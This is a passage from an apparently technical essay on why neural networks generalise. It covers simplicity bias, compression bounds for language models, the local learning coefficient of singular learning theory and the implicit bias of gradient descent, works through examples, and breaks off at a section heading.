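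Wilson accepts that the usual measure of flatness has this defect, but denies that the observed link with generalisation is an accident, because flatter solutions tend to be more compressible. The objection rules out flatness as a definition of simplicity, but it does not affect the PAC-Bayes theorem, which holds for any prior fixed in advance, though a poor prior gives a loose bound. The local learning coefficient (LLC), which measures how fast the volume of nearby good weights shrinks as the loss tolerance falls, avoids the defect because rescaling the weights does not change it.

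### Fitting noise without a neural network

Wilson also argues that there is nothing peculiar to neural networks about fitting noise and still generalising. One of his examples is a polynomial with powers of x up to 150 and a penalty on each coefficient that grows with the power:

loss = misfit to the data + Σ γʲwⱼ², with γ > 1

If the data lie near a straight line, the polynomial fits them with the low powers and the other coefficients stay close to zero. If the data are pure noise, it can still fit them by using the high powers. Wilson calls such a penalty a soft inductive bias, because it makes some solutions less likely without excluding any. A Gaussian process, an older statistical method, likewise fitted CIFAR-10 perfectly when some of the labels were wrong, and still did reasonably well on new photographs.

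The polynomial is fitted with an explicit penalty, but a network trained without regularisation has no such penalty. Wilson's analogy therefore depends on evidence that ordinary training has an effect similar to the penalty's.

### A bias towards simple Boolean functions

Mingard, Rees and colleagues looked for this bias in a problem small enough to analyse closely (*Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, 2025; preprint 2023). The networks learned functions that take seven yes-or-no inputs and return yes or no. The inputs have 128 possible combinations, so there are 2¹²⁸ such functions, or about 3 × 10³⁸.

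The team sampled 100 million random weight settings for a ten-layer network and recorded the function each one computed. To estimate a function's complexity K, they wrote its 128 outputs as a string and applied a measure based on Lempel–Ziv compression, the family of methods behind many file compressors. The probability of a given function fell roughly as 2^(−K). The number of functions with complexity K grows roughly as 2^K, so a function picked uniformly at random would almost always be complex. In a random network, the falling probability cancels this growth, so the network is about as likely to compute a function of low complexity as one of high complexity.

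They then trained networks on 64 of the inputs and tested them on the other 64. About 2 × 10¹⁹ functions fit any such training set, and choosing among them at random does no better on the test than guessing. The trained networks did much better than guessing when the target function was simple, but poorly when it was very complex.

To test whether the bias towards simple functions explains generalisation, Mingard and colleagues weakened it. They drew the starting weights of networks with tanh units from a wider distribution, which makes complex functions more likely. These networks still fitted the training data but generalised much worse on simple targets. Even so, they strongly favoured simple functions, with the simplest about 10²⁵ times more probable than the average function. A preference for simplicity helps only if it is strong enough to outweigh the much larger number of complex functions.

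Wider starting weights might have harmed training in some other way, so the team tried to predict the results from random networks alone. A function that is wrong on a fraction ε of all inputs has a chance of about (1 − ε)^m of fitting m training examples. For each level of complexity, the team multiplied this chance for the best functions by the probability that a random network computes a function of that complexity. The result closely matched the complexities of the functions found by a variant of gradient descent. This is strong evidence that the bias was already present in the relation between weights and functions, at least in this small problem. Wider starting weights also worsened generalisation on MNIST and CIFAR-10, but those problems were too large for the full calculation.

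Simplicity does not explain why some architectures generalise better than others. Inception and the plain network in Zhang and colleagues' experiment both fitted the training data, but their test accuracies differed by 33 percentage points. Mingard also says in SciTechDaily's *Scientists Discover AI's Hidden "Occam's Razor" for Simplified Solutions* (2025) that researchers need to look beyond simplicity for the biases behind such differences.

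### Why larger models can overfit less

In 2019, Belkin and colleagues drew attention to a pattern called double descent. As a model grows, its test error first falls and then rises until the model is just large enough to fit the training data perfectly. Beyond that size, the error falls again. This second fall would be surprising if models were free to use all their capacity, because adding weights should then eventually make them worse.

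At the size where the data only just determine the weights, only one solution fits, and it must fit the noise too, often with very large weights. Beyond that size many solutions fit, so an inductive bias can select a better one. Suppose the cow-and-camel model had k cues instead of two, and that all the cues agreed in training. Any weights that add up to 1 would fit. Gradient descent starting from zero would make every weight 1/k, so the squares of the weights would add up to 1/k, which is 0.5 for two cues and 0.01 for a hundred. If each cue in a new photograph had an independent error with variance v, the error in the output would have variance v/k. The larger model would be more reliable because it averaged over more cues.

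Some researchers dispute that the second descent is real in every kind of model. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026) report in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* that Curth and colleagues showed in 2023 that the familiar U-shaped curve returns for several older methods if one counts effective rather than actual parameters. That work did not cover deep networks. Wilson explains the second descent in networks by arguing that flat, compressible solutions take up a larger share of weight space as the number of weights grows, though he regards the reason for this as an open question.

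Atanasov and his Harvard colleagues Jacob Zavatone-Veth and Cengiz Pehlevan offer another explanation, based on a solvable model. Spektrum's *ChatGPT, Claude und Co* reports that they found a process resembling renormalisation, a physics technique for summarising many small fluctuations in a few effective quantities. In their model, random fluctuations in the training data stabilise learning and prevent overfitting.

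Ridge regression, which penalises the squares of the weights, shows how a shortage of data can have this effect. With 3,000 independent inputs of variance 1 and 1,000 noiseless examples, the perfectly fitting solution with the smallest weights recovers on average a third of each true weight. With unlimited data, a ridge penalty of strength 2 would also shrink each weight to 1/(1 + 2) of its true value. The shortage of data therefore acts like a ridge penalty, even though none was added. More generally, an effective penalty κ preserves a fraction s/(s + κ) of the signal in a direction where the inputs have variance s. If κ is 2, this is 98% for s = 100 and about 5% for s = 0.1. The model therefore learns mostly the strong patterns, which helps only if those are the ones that matter. The calculation assumes fixed inputs, whereas a deep network learns its own representation of them.

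### Rules together with facts

Some of what a useful model learns cannot be compressed. Farné, Boncoraglio and Zdeborová (2026), in *The Rules-and-Facts Model for Simultaneous Generalization and Memorization in Neural Networks*, give the example of a language model that must learn the rule behind "jumped" but memorise "went". In the paper's setup, a fixed linear rule determines most of the training labels. The remaining fraction, ε, are set by coin toss and represent isolated facts. The learner is not told which labels are which, and has to apply the rule to new inputs while recalling the facts it has seen.

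The mathematical analysis covers linear models and kernel methods, which make predictions from a fixed measure of similarity between inputs. All the nonlinear kernels in the study can fit every training label if the penalty on complexity is small enough. But the penalty that gives the best results on new inputs is often larger, and with that penalty the model fails to recall some of the facts. Only certain kernels achieve both the best generalisation and perfect recall at the same penalty. In an experiment based on CIFAR-10, Farné and colleagues found that deeper networks, which learn their own representations, greatly reduced this trade-off.

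Memorised facts also make the description-length bound loose. Suppose a tenth of a million yes-or-no labels are coin tosses, so that about 5% of all labels contradict the rule. Recording which labels are exceptions takes at least 286,000 bits on average, so the bound allows a gap of 0.32 or more between training error and true error. But a network that had learned the rule and memorised the exceptions could have a true error close to 5%, caused by new coin tosses that contradict the rule. Compressing the network until it no longer stored the exceptions would give a much better bound, but only for the compressed network.

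### Bounds for language models

The usual measure of a language model's error is bits of surprise per token, and a bound on this error is non-vacuous if it is lower than the error from guessing evenly among all the tokens in the vocabulary. *Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs* (2026) obtains such bounds by counting the internal features a model uses (about 24,000 for GPT-2 Small and 16,000 for Gemma-2B) instead of its weights. All figures in the table are in bits per token.

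| Model | Even guessing | Measured loss | Bound from 32,000 samples | Bound from 200,000 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 15.62 | 7.37 | 20.11 | 14.84 |
| Gemma-2B | 17.97 | about 6.4 | 15.42 | 13.60 |

With 32,000 samples, the bound for GPT-2 Small is vacuous. With 200,000, it is barely informative. The bound of 14.84 bits equals the loss from guessing evenly among about 29,000 of the roughly 50,000 tokens in the vocabulary, while the measured loss is equivalent to guessing among about 165. Gemma-2B, the larger model, has the tighter bound, which fits Wilson's claim that recent bounds improve with size. Still, these bounds account for only a small part of how well the models predict text.

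Better bounds may be possible when training changes only something short, such as a prompt. *Prompts Generalize with Low Data* (2025) studies prompt selection for a model whose weights stay fixed. A prompt of 20 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000 takes about 312 bits to specify. With 1,000 examples and δ = 0.01, the bound on the generalisation gap is about 0.33, but with 100 examples it is 1.05, which is vacuous. To address this, the paper uses a more informative prior, which assigns fewer bits to prompts that are likely to work. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) extends this kind of analysis to reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check.

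### Whether simplicity does the explaining

Sterkenburg and colleagues accept that compression bounds can be informative but deny that the bounds show that simple functions are better. The derivation above allows any function to have a short codeword, whether or not it is simple. For example, a person could assign a one-bit codeword to an enormous arbitrary table of answers before seeing the data. If that table then fit a million examples, it would have an excellent guarantee. The guarantee works because few functions can have short codewords, so a good fit by one of them is unlikely to be luck. Sterkenburg and colleagues make the same point about classical theory, in which a small class of functions generalises reliably even if every function in it is complicated.

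In their view, a compression bound is tight only when the functions that fit the data have short descriptions in the chosen code, which is an assumption about the data. Wilson responds by citing 2024 work by Goldblum and colleagues, which found that real data and neural networks both tend towards low Kolmogorov complexity. The choice of code is also less arbitrary than the table example suggests, because switching between two general-purpose programming languages changes every description length by at most a fixed amount, the length of a program that translates between them. However, that amount may be large compared with the description lengths of the functions in question.

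Wilson is right that a network which compresses well in an ordinary code has a valid guarantee, whatever makes it compress well, but Sterkenburg and colleagues rightly object that this does not explain why networks trained on real data compress well. How well the simplicity bias matches the data may also vary by subject. Sterkenburg and colleagues cite Teney and colleagues (2025), who found that the simplicity bias of a standard type of network suits image classification but not data in tables.

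### Two short functions that fit

The bound applies only to inputs from the training distribution, because Hoeffding's inequality requires the examples and the new inputs to come from the same distribution. In the cow-and-camel model, the weights (1, 0) and (0, 1) take the same number of bits to describe. Both have a true error of zero, because the training distribution contains no cows on sand. The bound is correct for both, even though they classify a photograph of a cow on sand differently.

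The bracket task has the same problem. Suppose the counting rule and the nesting rule can each be written as a program of at most 1,000 bits. With a million training strings and δ = 0.01, the bound guarantees an error below 2% for each rule on strings from the training distribution. But the rules disagree on strings such as ")(", which never occur in that distribution.

A bias of the form 2^(−K) would give stronger predictions than the bound, because it makes a function that is ten bits shorter about a thousand times more likely. The counting rule is probably shorter than the nesting rule in most programming languages, because it leaves out one of the nesting rule's conditions. But it may not be shorter in the code that best describes a given network's bias, and this leaves open whether the shorter rule is usually the one people intended. A bias that depends only on length also does not predict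 which of two equally long functions a network will learn, such as classifying by the animal or classifying by the ground.

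## The view that the geometry of the loss selects the solution

The amount of weight space around each solution may determine which of two equally short rules a network learns. Flat minima are surrounded by more low-loss weight settings than sharp ones, so training may be more likely to end in a flat one.

Singular learning theory (SLT), developed by the statistician Sumio Watanabe, turns this idea into theorems about Bayesian learners. Rather than settling on one network, a Bayesian learner starts with a probability for every setting of the weights (the prior) and updates these probabilities as examples arrive to give the posterior. Developers train networks by gradient descent instead, so the theorems predict the result only if the two kinds of learning favour the same solutions.

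### Why counting weights fails

Classical statistics charges a model for each of its weights. In a well-behaved model with d weights, n examples determine each weight to within about 1/√n, so the weights that remain plausible fill about n^(−d/2) of the original volume. Minus the logarithm of this fraction is

(d/2) ln n

and statisticians use it as a penalty for complexity when they compare models. With a million weights and a million examples, the penalty is about 6.9 million, or 6.9 per example. A classifier with ten classes has a loss of only 2.3 per example if it guesses evenly. By this count, nobody should ever choose a network with a million weights over guessing.

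The derivation assumes that different weights give different predictions and that every small change in the weights alters the predictions. *The Local Learning Coefficient* (Lau, Furman and colleagues, 2023) follows Watanabe in calling a model regular if it meets both conditions and singular if it does not. Neural networks meet neither condition. Swapping two hidden units leaves the function unchanged, and if a unit's outgoing weights are all zero, its incoming weights can take any value without affecting the output. In the cow-and-camel model, the training photographs determine w₁ + w₂ but not w₁ − w₂. More photographs therefore shrink the plausible region in only one direction, so the correct penalty is ½ ln n, even though the model has two weights.

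Adding curvature to the formula does not fix it. The usual refinement includes the logarithm of the determinant of the Hessian, the matrix of the loss's second derivatives. If the loss is flat in any direction, that determinant is zero and its logarithm is undefined.

### Measuring how fast the good region shrinks

SLT replaces the number of weights with a measurement of volume. Take a local minimum of the loss, computed over the whole training distribution, and draw a small ball around it. Let V(ε) be the volume of the weights in the ball whose loss is within ε of the minimum. As ε approaches zero,

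V(ε) ≈ c × ε^λ × (ln(1/ε))^(m−1)

for some constant c. The exponent λ is the local learning coefficient (LLC), and the whole number m is its multiplicity. A smaller λ means that the volume shrinks more slowly as the tolerance falls, and so that more of the nearby weights are almost as good as the best.

For the loss w₁² + w₂², the weights whose loss is within ε of the minimum form a disc of radius √ε. Its area, πε, is proportional to ε, so λ = 1 and m = 1.

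For the loss w₁²w₂², with both weights between −1 and 1, the minimum is a cross made up of the two axes. Weights within ε of it satisfy |w₁w₂| ≤ √ε. In the quarter where both weights are positive, w₂ can take any value up to 1 if w₁ is below √ε, and any value up to √ε/w₁ otherwise. Integrating over w₁ and multiplying by four gives an area of

4√ε × (1 + ½ ln(1/ε))

so λ = ½, and the logarithmic factor makes m = 2.

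| Tolerance ε | Area for w₁² + w₂² | Area for w₁²w₂² |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.0314 | 1.32 |
| 0.0001 | 0.000314 | 0.224 |
| 0.000001 | 0.00000314 | 0.0316 |

The logarithm comes from the crossing point. Away from it, for example near (0.5, 0), the loss is about 0.25w₂², so the good weights form a plain strip with λ = ½ and m = 1.

We can think of λ as half an effective number of weights. *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers* (Hoogland, Wang and colleagues, 2024) gives the rule for losses that are sums of separate terms. A direction in which the loss rises as the square of the distance contributes ½ to λ, one in which it rises as the fourth power contributes ¼, and one that doesn't change the loss contributes nothing. In a regular model every direction contributes ½, so λ takes its classical value, d/2. In a singular model λ is at most d/2 and often much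 less.

The steepness of the loss does not affect the LLC. The loss 100w₁² + w₂² also has λ = 1, which is why Hoogland and colleagues advise against picturing the LLC as the breadth of a basin. Rescaling the weights leaves the LLC unchanged for the same reason. In the model that outputs abx, for example, λ is ½ at both (1, 1) and (10, 0.1). Lau and colleagues prove that no smooth, reversible change of variables alters the LLC. Such a change multiplies small volumes by a factor between two fixed limits, which can alter c but not the exponent.

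At any given tolerance, the good region for 100w₁² + w₂² has only a tenth of the area of the one for w₁² + w₂², but both have the same LLC. Two basins with the same λ can therefore have very different volumes, and differences in λ determine which basin is larger only when ε is small enough for them to outweigh differences in c.

### Values for networks with one hidden layer

λ is hard to calculate exactly. The general method is to change variables until the loss becomes a product of powers, as w₁²w₂² already is, and read λ off the exponents. Mathematicians have done this for only a few families of networks. Kurumadani (2026), in *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks*, gives an upper bound on λ for a broader family, networks with an input layer, one hidden layer and an output layer.

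Kurumadani explains the bound as a shopping problem. The budget is the number of weights coming into the redundant hidden units, and the limit on purchases is the number of weights going out of them. The items for sale correspond to terms in the power series of the hidden units' function, and terms of higher power cost more. The redundant units' contribution to the bound on 2λ is the largest number of items one can buy, starting with the cheapest and allowing fractions.

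Suppose a network has one input, one output and 100 hidden tanh units, and the correct output is always zero apart from noise, so that every unit is redundant. The power series of tanh contains only odd powers, so its terms have degrees 1, 3, 5 and so on. The first ten degrees add up to 100, the number of redundant units, so 2λ is at most 10 and λ at most 5 when all the weights are zero. The classical count, which is half the number of weights, would give λ = 100 for this network's 200 weights.

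Kurumadani's formula agrees with the values already known for one input, but it can be too high for two or more. The proof also assumes that some setting of the weights reproduces the true source of the data exactly, which is unlikely for a network trained on photographs or text.

### The trade between loss and complexity

For a Bayesian learner, the LLC determines how much probability a region of weight space ends up with. Let L(w) be the average loss on n examples, where the loss is minus the logarithm of the probability the network assigned to the correct answer. The posterior probability of w is then proportional to its prior probability times e^(−nL(w)). The total of this product over a region is proportional to the region's posterior probability, and minus the logarithm of that total is the region's free energy, F. The region with the lowest free energy therefore has the most probability.

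A rough argument shows how F depends on λ. Weights whose loss is more than about 1/n above the region's minimum contribute little, because e^(−nL) falls by a factor of e with each further 1/n. The total is therefore about e^(−nL) at the minimum, multiplied by the volume V(1/n), which is roughly n^(−λ). Taking minus the logarithm gives

F ≈ nL + λ ln n

where L is now the loss at the minimum. Watanabe's theorem makes this precise, with a further term −(m − 1) ln ln n and a remainder that stays bounded as n grows.

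The first term grows in proportion to n and the second only as its logarithm, so the balance between fit and complexity changes as data accumulate. Suppose basin A is simpler and basin B is more accurate. A has the lower free energy as long as

n / ln n < (LLC of B − LLC of A) / (loss of A − loss of B)

If the LLCs differ by 5 and the losses by 0.01, the right-hand side is 500, and n / ln n reaches 500 near n = 4,170. The table shows the odds between the two basins for values of n below and above this, leaving out the smaller terms.

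| Examples | Cost of A's extra loss | Cost of B's extra complexity | Odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10 | 34.5 | 45 billion to 1 for A |
| 4,000 | 40 | 41.5 | 4 to 1 for A |
| 4,170 | 41.7 | 41.7 | even |
| 5,000 | 50 | 42.6 | 1,700 to 1 for B |

The switch is abrupt, even though only the amount of data has changed. Hitchcock, Delaney and colleagues (2026), in *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data*, call the regions where posterior probability collects "internal models" and describe Bayesian learning as selection between them as the dataset grows. Statisticians normally use free energy to choose between separate models, but the same calculation can be used to compare solutions inside one network.

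When two solutions have equal loss, the right-hand side is infinite, so there is no switch. The odds in favour of the simpler basin grow as n raised to the difference in LLC. With a difference of 5, a thousand examples give odds of about 10¹⁵ to 1. SLT's answer to underspecification is therefore that, when several solutions fit the data equally well, a Bayesian learner with enough data puts nearly all its probability near those with the smallest LLC.

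The smaller terms matter when the basins have similar free energies. If the prior and the constant c gave basin B an advantage of 3 in free energy, the switch in the example would come about 350 training examples earlier. The expansion holds only in the limit of many examples for a fixed network, and it does not show how many are enough for a network with billions of weights. Lau and colleagues add that its technical conditions hold automatically if the network can represent the true source of the data, but that it is unclear how reasonable these conditions are for real data.

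### Generalisation error

The same coefficient controls how well a Bayesian learner predicts new inputs from the training distribution. As Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, sets out, Watanabe proved that the expected error is approximately

λ / n

when the learner averages its predictions over the posterior and the network can represent the truth. The error here is the average extra loss compared with knowing the true probabilities. For the network of 100 tanh units and 1,000 examples, it is 5/1,000, or 0.005, where the classical count would give 0.1. Among solutions that fit the truth equally well, the posterior therefore concentrates on the neighbourhoods that this formula marks as generalising best.

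That result does not cover networks trained in other ways. For those, the evidence linking a low LLC to good generalisation was experimental until Muta and Imaizumi (2026), in *Singularity-Induced Local Complexity for High-Dimensional Learning Models*, proved two inequalities that do not depend on the learning method. One is that the rank of the Hessian at a local minimum is at most 2λ, so a small λ guarantees a small rank. The rank counts the directions in which the loss curves quadratically, and some researchers use it as an effective number of weights. A small rank does not guarantee a small λ, because the two sides can differ. For w₁² + w₂² both equal 2, but at the centre of w₁²w₂² the rank is 0 and 2λ is 1, since the loss there depends on both weights and has no quadratic part.

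The other inequality limits how many substantially different functions lie near a best solution. The covering number is the smallest number of functions such that every network in the neighbourhood has losses within τ of one of them on all inputs. Muta and Imaizumi show that, for constants C and ρ and any τ above ρ, it is at most

(1 + C/(τ − ρ))^(2λ)

A covering number serves much the same purpose in a generalisation bound as the number of short codewords did in the compression bound. If C/(τ − ρ) is 9 and λ is 5, the covering number is at most 10¹⁰. With 200 weights in place of 2λ, the same expression would allow 10²⁰⁰. The formula does not include the number of weights, which makes the result attractive for very large models. But the theorem guarantees only that suitable constants exist, so the number of weights could still affect their size, and it gives no bound below the threshold ρ.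 It also requires that the network can represent the best possible predictor.

### Simple for which network, and on which data?

The word "simple" has changed its meaning since the discussion of compression. Kolmogorov complexity belongs to a function, whichever network computes it. The LLC depends on how a particular network represents the function. Lau and colleagues construct a case in which the two disagree, using a model with a single weight w between 0 and 1:

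output = w⁸ × f₁(x) + (1 − w⁸) × f₂(x)

Here f₁ is a very simple function, such as one that returns its input, and f₂ is a huge random table. If f₁ is the correct function, the best weight is 1, the loss rises as the square of the distance from it, and λ is ½. If f₂ is correct, the best weight is 0, the loss rises as the sixteenth power of w, and λ is 1/16. In this model, the weight needs less precision to represent the random table than to represent the simple function.

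Lau and colleagues include the example partly in response to Skalse, who argued in 2023 that SLT does not by itself explain why networks favour simple functions. They agree that such an explanation would be circular, since a low LLC only means that a function is easy for that network to represent. They suspect that real networks differ from the example, because weights in a deep network act more like a program's source code than like a dial that blends two ready-made functions. If so, the LLC might track description length after all, but nobody has proved it.

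The LLC also depends on the training distribution. In the cow-and-camel model, the loss rises quadratically away from the line of perfect solutions, so λ is ½ everywhere on the line. The weights that classify by the animal and those that classify by the ground have the same LLC, and only the prior distinguishes them. If the training distribution included cows on sand, the weights that classify by the animal, (1, 0), would become the only minimum, and their λ would rise to 1. Because the LLC describes the loss only on inputs like those in training, it does not indicate which cue the network uses. Levine stresses that the theory does not guarantee that the selected solution is the intended one.

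### Estimating the coefficient in a trained network

Since exact values are out of reach for most networks, Lau and colleagues estimate λ by sampling. Starting from the trained weights w*, they explore the neighbourhood with a procedure that resembles training. Each step moves the weights down the slope of the loss on a small batch of examples, pulls them slightly back towards w*, and adds random noise. The estimate compares the average loss L over the weights visited with the loss at w*:

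estimate of λ = nβ × (average L − L at w*), with β = 1 / ln n

The factor β weakens the influence of the data, so the sampler can explore more widely. Without the pull, the procedure would visit weights with probability proportional to e^(−nβL). The volume of weights at excess loss ε scales as ε^(λ−1), so the probability of an excess loss ε is proportional to ε^(λ−1) × e^(−nβε), which has mean λ/(nβ). Multiplying the average excess loss by nβ therefore gives λ. With 50,000 examples, nβ is about 4,620, so an average excess loss of 0.02 would give an estimate of about 92 for λ.

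Lau and colleagues tested the method on deep linear networks, which multiply their input by a series of matrices with no nonlinear step in between. Miki Aoyagi had already derived exact learning coefficients for these networks. The team generated between 54 and 100 random networks at each of six sizes, from about a thousand to 100 million weights. The estimates tracked the exact values closely, even when the team first had to find a minimum by stochastic gradient descent. This is good evidence that the estimator works at scale, though only for networks whose outputs are linear in their inputs. The mathematical argument is also incomplete, because it is still a conjecture that the pull towards w* leaves λ unchanged.

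They then trained ResNet18, an image classifier, on CIFAR-10 with different training settings, using five random seeds for each. Higher learning rates (step sizes), smaller batches and more momentum (the share of each step carried over into the next) all led to lower LLC estimates and higher test accuracy. Most of the runs had reached a training loss of zero, so the difference could not be seen in the loss. This is what we would expect if these settings push training towards simpler solutions. Nobody knows the true LLCs of these networks, so only comparisons between the estimates are meaningful.

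Even comparisons depend on how the sampler is set up. If its steps are too small, it does not reach equilibrium and the estimate is too low. If they are too large, numerical errors make the estimate too high or infinite. A weak pull lets the sampler escape to a region of lower loss, which can produce a negative estimate, while a strong pull masks the effect of the loss's shape. Lau and colleagues provided diagnostics for choosing the settings and removed the few failed ResNet18 estimates by hand.

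Researchers also have to choose the size of the neighbourhood. *Almost Bayesian* (2025) points out that widening it cannot increase the theoretical λ, because a region's coefficient is the smallest found at any point inside it. With a wider neighbourhood, the coefficient may therefore reflect a more degenerate solution nearby instead of the one under study.

In practice the tolerance is also well above zero. For their language model, Hoogland and colleagues replaced n with the batch size of 100 in the factor nβ, which reduced the factor to about 22. The original formula would have given about 72,000 for a million examples. At 22, an estimate of 10 means that the sampled weights have an average loss 0.46 higher than the trained weights, which is a large drop in accuracy for a language model. The estimate then describes the loss surface at some distance from the solution, and may differ from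 the limit in the definition.

### Stages in small transformers

Hoogland and colleagues used the estimator to follow two small transformers through training. One was a language model with about three million weights and two layers of attention heads, the components that move information between positions in a text. The other had about 50,000 weights and learned to do regression. Each of its inputs contained several example pairs (x, y) that followed a hidden linear rule, with some noise, and the model had to predict y for a new x.

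They estimated the LLC at many points during training and marked a boundary wherever the curve levelled off. This gave five stages for each model. They then looked for changes in behaviour and internal structure that matched the stages.

| Model | Training steps | Main change |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 0–900 | Predicts the next token from the current one alone |
| Language | 900–6,500 | Learns common sequences of three or four tokens and begins to use position |
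| Language | 6,500–8,500 | Forms heads that attend to the previous token |
| Language | 8,500–17,000 | Forms induction heads |
| Regression | 0–1,000 | Ignores the examples and predicts about zero |
| Regression | 1,000–40,000 | Learns to use the examples |
| Regression | 40,000–126,000 | Gets worse on unusually large inputs |
| Regression | 126,000–320,000 | Continues to get worse on them |

An induction head finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and raises the probability of whatever followed it there. It relies on heads that attend to the previous token, so the third and fourth stages build two halves of one circuit. The heads that would later form this circuit began writing to and reading from the same internal directions during the second stage, before this was visible in their attention patterns or the model's outputs. To test when position became important, the team disabled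 the part of the model that encodes it and found that this hurt performance from the second stage onwards.

Hoogland and colleagues found no significant change in the fifth stage of either model. They searched for matching changes after fixing the stage boundaries, so a few matches could be coincidence, but similar stages appeared with other seeds. In the regression model, statistics based on the Hessian did not show the clear boundaries that the LLC did. They call the evidence preliminary and leave open whether changes in degeneracy cause the changes in structure.

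The LLC fell in the language model's third stage and in the third and fourth stages of the regression model, where many weights in the final normalisation layer shrank to zero and the outputs stopped depending on much of the network. A Bayesian learner trading simplicity for accuracy would instead be expected to show the LLC rising as the loss falls. A drop in the LLC at constant loss reduces free energy, but it would have done so at any earlier time too, so free energy alone cannot explain the timing of the change. Hoogland and colleagues say that fully explaining these stages remains an open problem.

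The regression model's late stages also show that a lower LLC does not guarantee better accuracy outside the training distribution. As the model became simpler by this measure, it kept improving on typical inputs but became less accurate on inputs much larger than those in its training distribution.

Much of this work applies the estimator at points where the LLC is not defined. The definition requires a local minimum, and a network is usually not at one midway through training. It may be near a saddle, where the loss rises in some directions and falls in others. For the loss w₁² − w₂², half of any small disc around the origin has a loss below zero, so the volume of weights with loss below ε does not shrink to zero as ε does, and it has no scaling exponent. This directly affects the theory of stages, because deep linear networks learn by moving from one saddle to the next, with long plateaus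 in between.

Levine suggests counting the weights whose loss is within ε of the saddle's loss on either side. For w₁² − w₂² that volume shrinks as ε ln(1/ε), which would give an exponent of 1, but no one has yet shown that this volume controls anything in training. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025) instead measures the volume of weights whose outputs stay close to those of the trained network. Any network minimises the difference from its own outputs, so this measure can be used at any point in training. It also needs few samples, whereas the estimator of Lau and colleagues needs many passes through the data. Hoogland and colleagues kept Lau's estimator and report that it was stable throughout training if the pull towards the current weights was strong enough.

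### Gradient descent is not Bayesian sampling

All the selection theorems concern a Bayesian learner, which considers every setting of the weights at once, whereas gradient descent follows a single path downhill. This difference happens not to matter in the cow-and-camel model if the starting weights are drawn from the Bayesian learner's bell-shaped prior, with equal spread in every direction, because neither procedure then changes the distribution of w₁ − w₂. The spread of answers for a cow on sand across many seeds is therefore the same as the Bayesian learner's uncertainty about the answer.

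A model with one weight is enough to separate them. Let the loss be

(w − 1)² × (w + 1)⁴

which is zero at w = 1, where λ is ½, and at w = −1, where λ is ¼. The slope changes direction at w = 1/3, so gradient descent with small steps ends at −1 from any start below 1/3 and at 1 from any start above it. If the starts are spread evenly between −2 and 2, about 58% of runs end at −1, however many examples there are. For a Bayesian learner with the same even prior, the odds in favour of −1 are about 2.9 × n^(1/4). That is 29 to 1 with 10,000 examples and 290 to 1 with 100 million. The share of runs that gradient descent sends to a solution depends on the size of the area that drains into it, while the Bayesian share depends on the volume of nearly perfect weights at the bottom.

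Stochastic gradient descent lies between the two, because the noise from using small batches can carry a run over a barrier. With the right kind and amount of added noise, it becomes the sampler that Lau and colleagues use. Levine cites work by Khan and Rue that derives stochastic gradient descent as an approximation to a Bayesian update, but he regards the connection between SLT and ordinary training as a central open question. Hoogland and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Chen and colleagues of small autoencoders, networks that compress an input and reconstruct it. Both Bayesian learning and stochastic gradient descent jumped between ways of encoding the input, and the estimated LLC jumped at the same moments. However, a Bayesian learner switches as it receives more examples, while a network in training switches as it takes more steps, often on data it has already seen.

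Using the LLC to measure a network does not require training to agree with the Bayesian posterior. Hitchcock and colleagues treat the neighbourhood of the weights at each point in training as its own small Bayesian model and use it to study the network, however the weights got there. The claim that geometry selects the solution is stronger because it requires training to reach basins roughly in proportion to their posterior probability. The ResNet18 results are compatible with that claim but do not test it, because they compare training settings rather than how often runs under one setting reach different solutions.

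## The view that the path of training selects the solution

A third account of generalisation is that the path gradient descent takes through weight space determines which of the solutions with equal loss it reaches. For a given network and dataset, the path depends mainly on the starting weights, the update rule and the step size. In some simple models, one can calculate the solution exactly, including the model's output on a kind of input absent from the training data.

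### Linear models

In the cow-and-camel model, every step moves the weights along the direction (1, 1). A run that starts at (0, 0) therefore ends at (0.5, 0.5), and a run that starts at (1, −1) ends at (1.5, −0.5), where the output for a cow on sand is 2. Each run ends at the solution nearest to its start, because its path meets the line of solutions at a right angle.

The size of the cues matters too. Suppose the animal's shape is now 3 or −3, while the ground is still 1 or −1. A cow on grass is then (3, 1), so every step moves the weights along (3, 1), and training from zero ends at (0.3, 0.1). For a cow on sand, (3, −1), the model outputs 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, which is close to the 1 it outputs for a cow on grass. If the ground were the larger cue, the output would be −0.8. In general, when the cues conflict and one is k times as large as the other, the output has the sign of the larger cue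 and a size of (k² − 1)/(k² + 1).

Description length and the LLC do not explain this preference. Rescaling a cue barely changes the length of either rule, and λ is still ½ everywhere on the line. But a Bayesian learner with a bell-shaped prior centred on zero would favour the same point, since (0.3, 0.1) is the zero-loss point closest to zero. The example therefore shows how a path can select a solution, but not that gradient descent and Bayesian learning select different ones. Researchers have replaced gradient descent with random search to distinguish the two in real networks.

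The calculation also gives the effect of the seed. A start at (a, b) changes the answer for a cow on sand from 0.8 to

0.8 + 0.6a − 1.8b

If the starting weights have a standard deviation of 0.1, almost every run outputs "cow". With a standard deviation of 1, about a third of runs output "camel", although all of them fit the training data perfectly.

The same reasoning works for linear regression with any number of weights. The slope of the squared error is a sum of training inputs, each multiplied by some number, so a run that starts from zero ends at weights w that are also such a sum. Any other solution has the form w + v, where v gives an output of zero on every training input. This makes v perpendicular to all the training inputs and therefore to w. By Pythagoras's theorem,

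|w + v|² = |w|² + |v|²

so w is the shortest solution, which statisticians call the minimum-norm solution. The order of the examples makes no difference as long as training reaches zero loss, because the slope on every batch is a sum of the same kind.

A different update rule can lead to a different solution. Suppose each step uses only the sign of the slope and moves every weight by the same amount. Starting from zero, the model with the larger shape cue would end at (0.25, 0.25) and output 0.5 for a cow on sand instead of 0.8. Adam, an optimiser common in language-model training, similarly makes the steps for different weights more equal. Simon and colleagues list as an open problem why such methods consistently outperform plain stochastic gradient descent on large language models.

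### Classification and the widest margin

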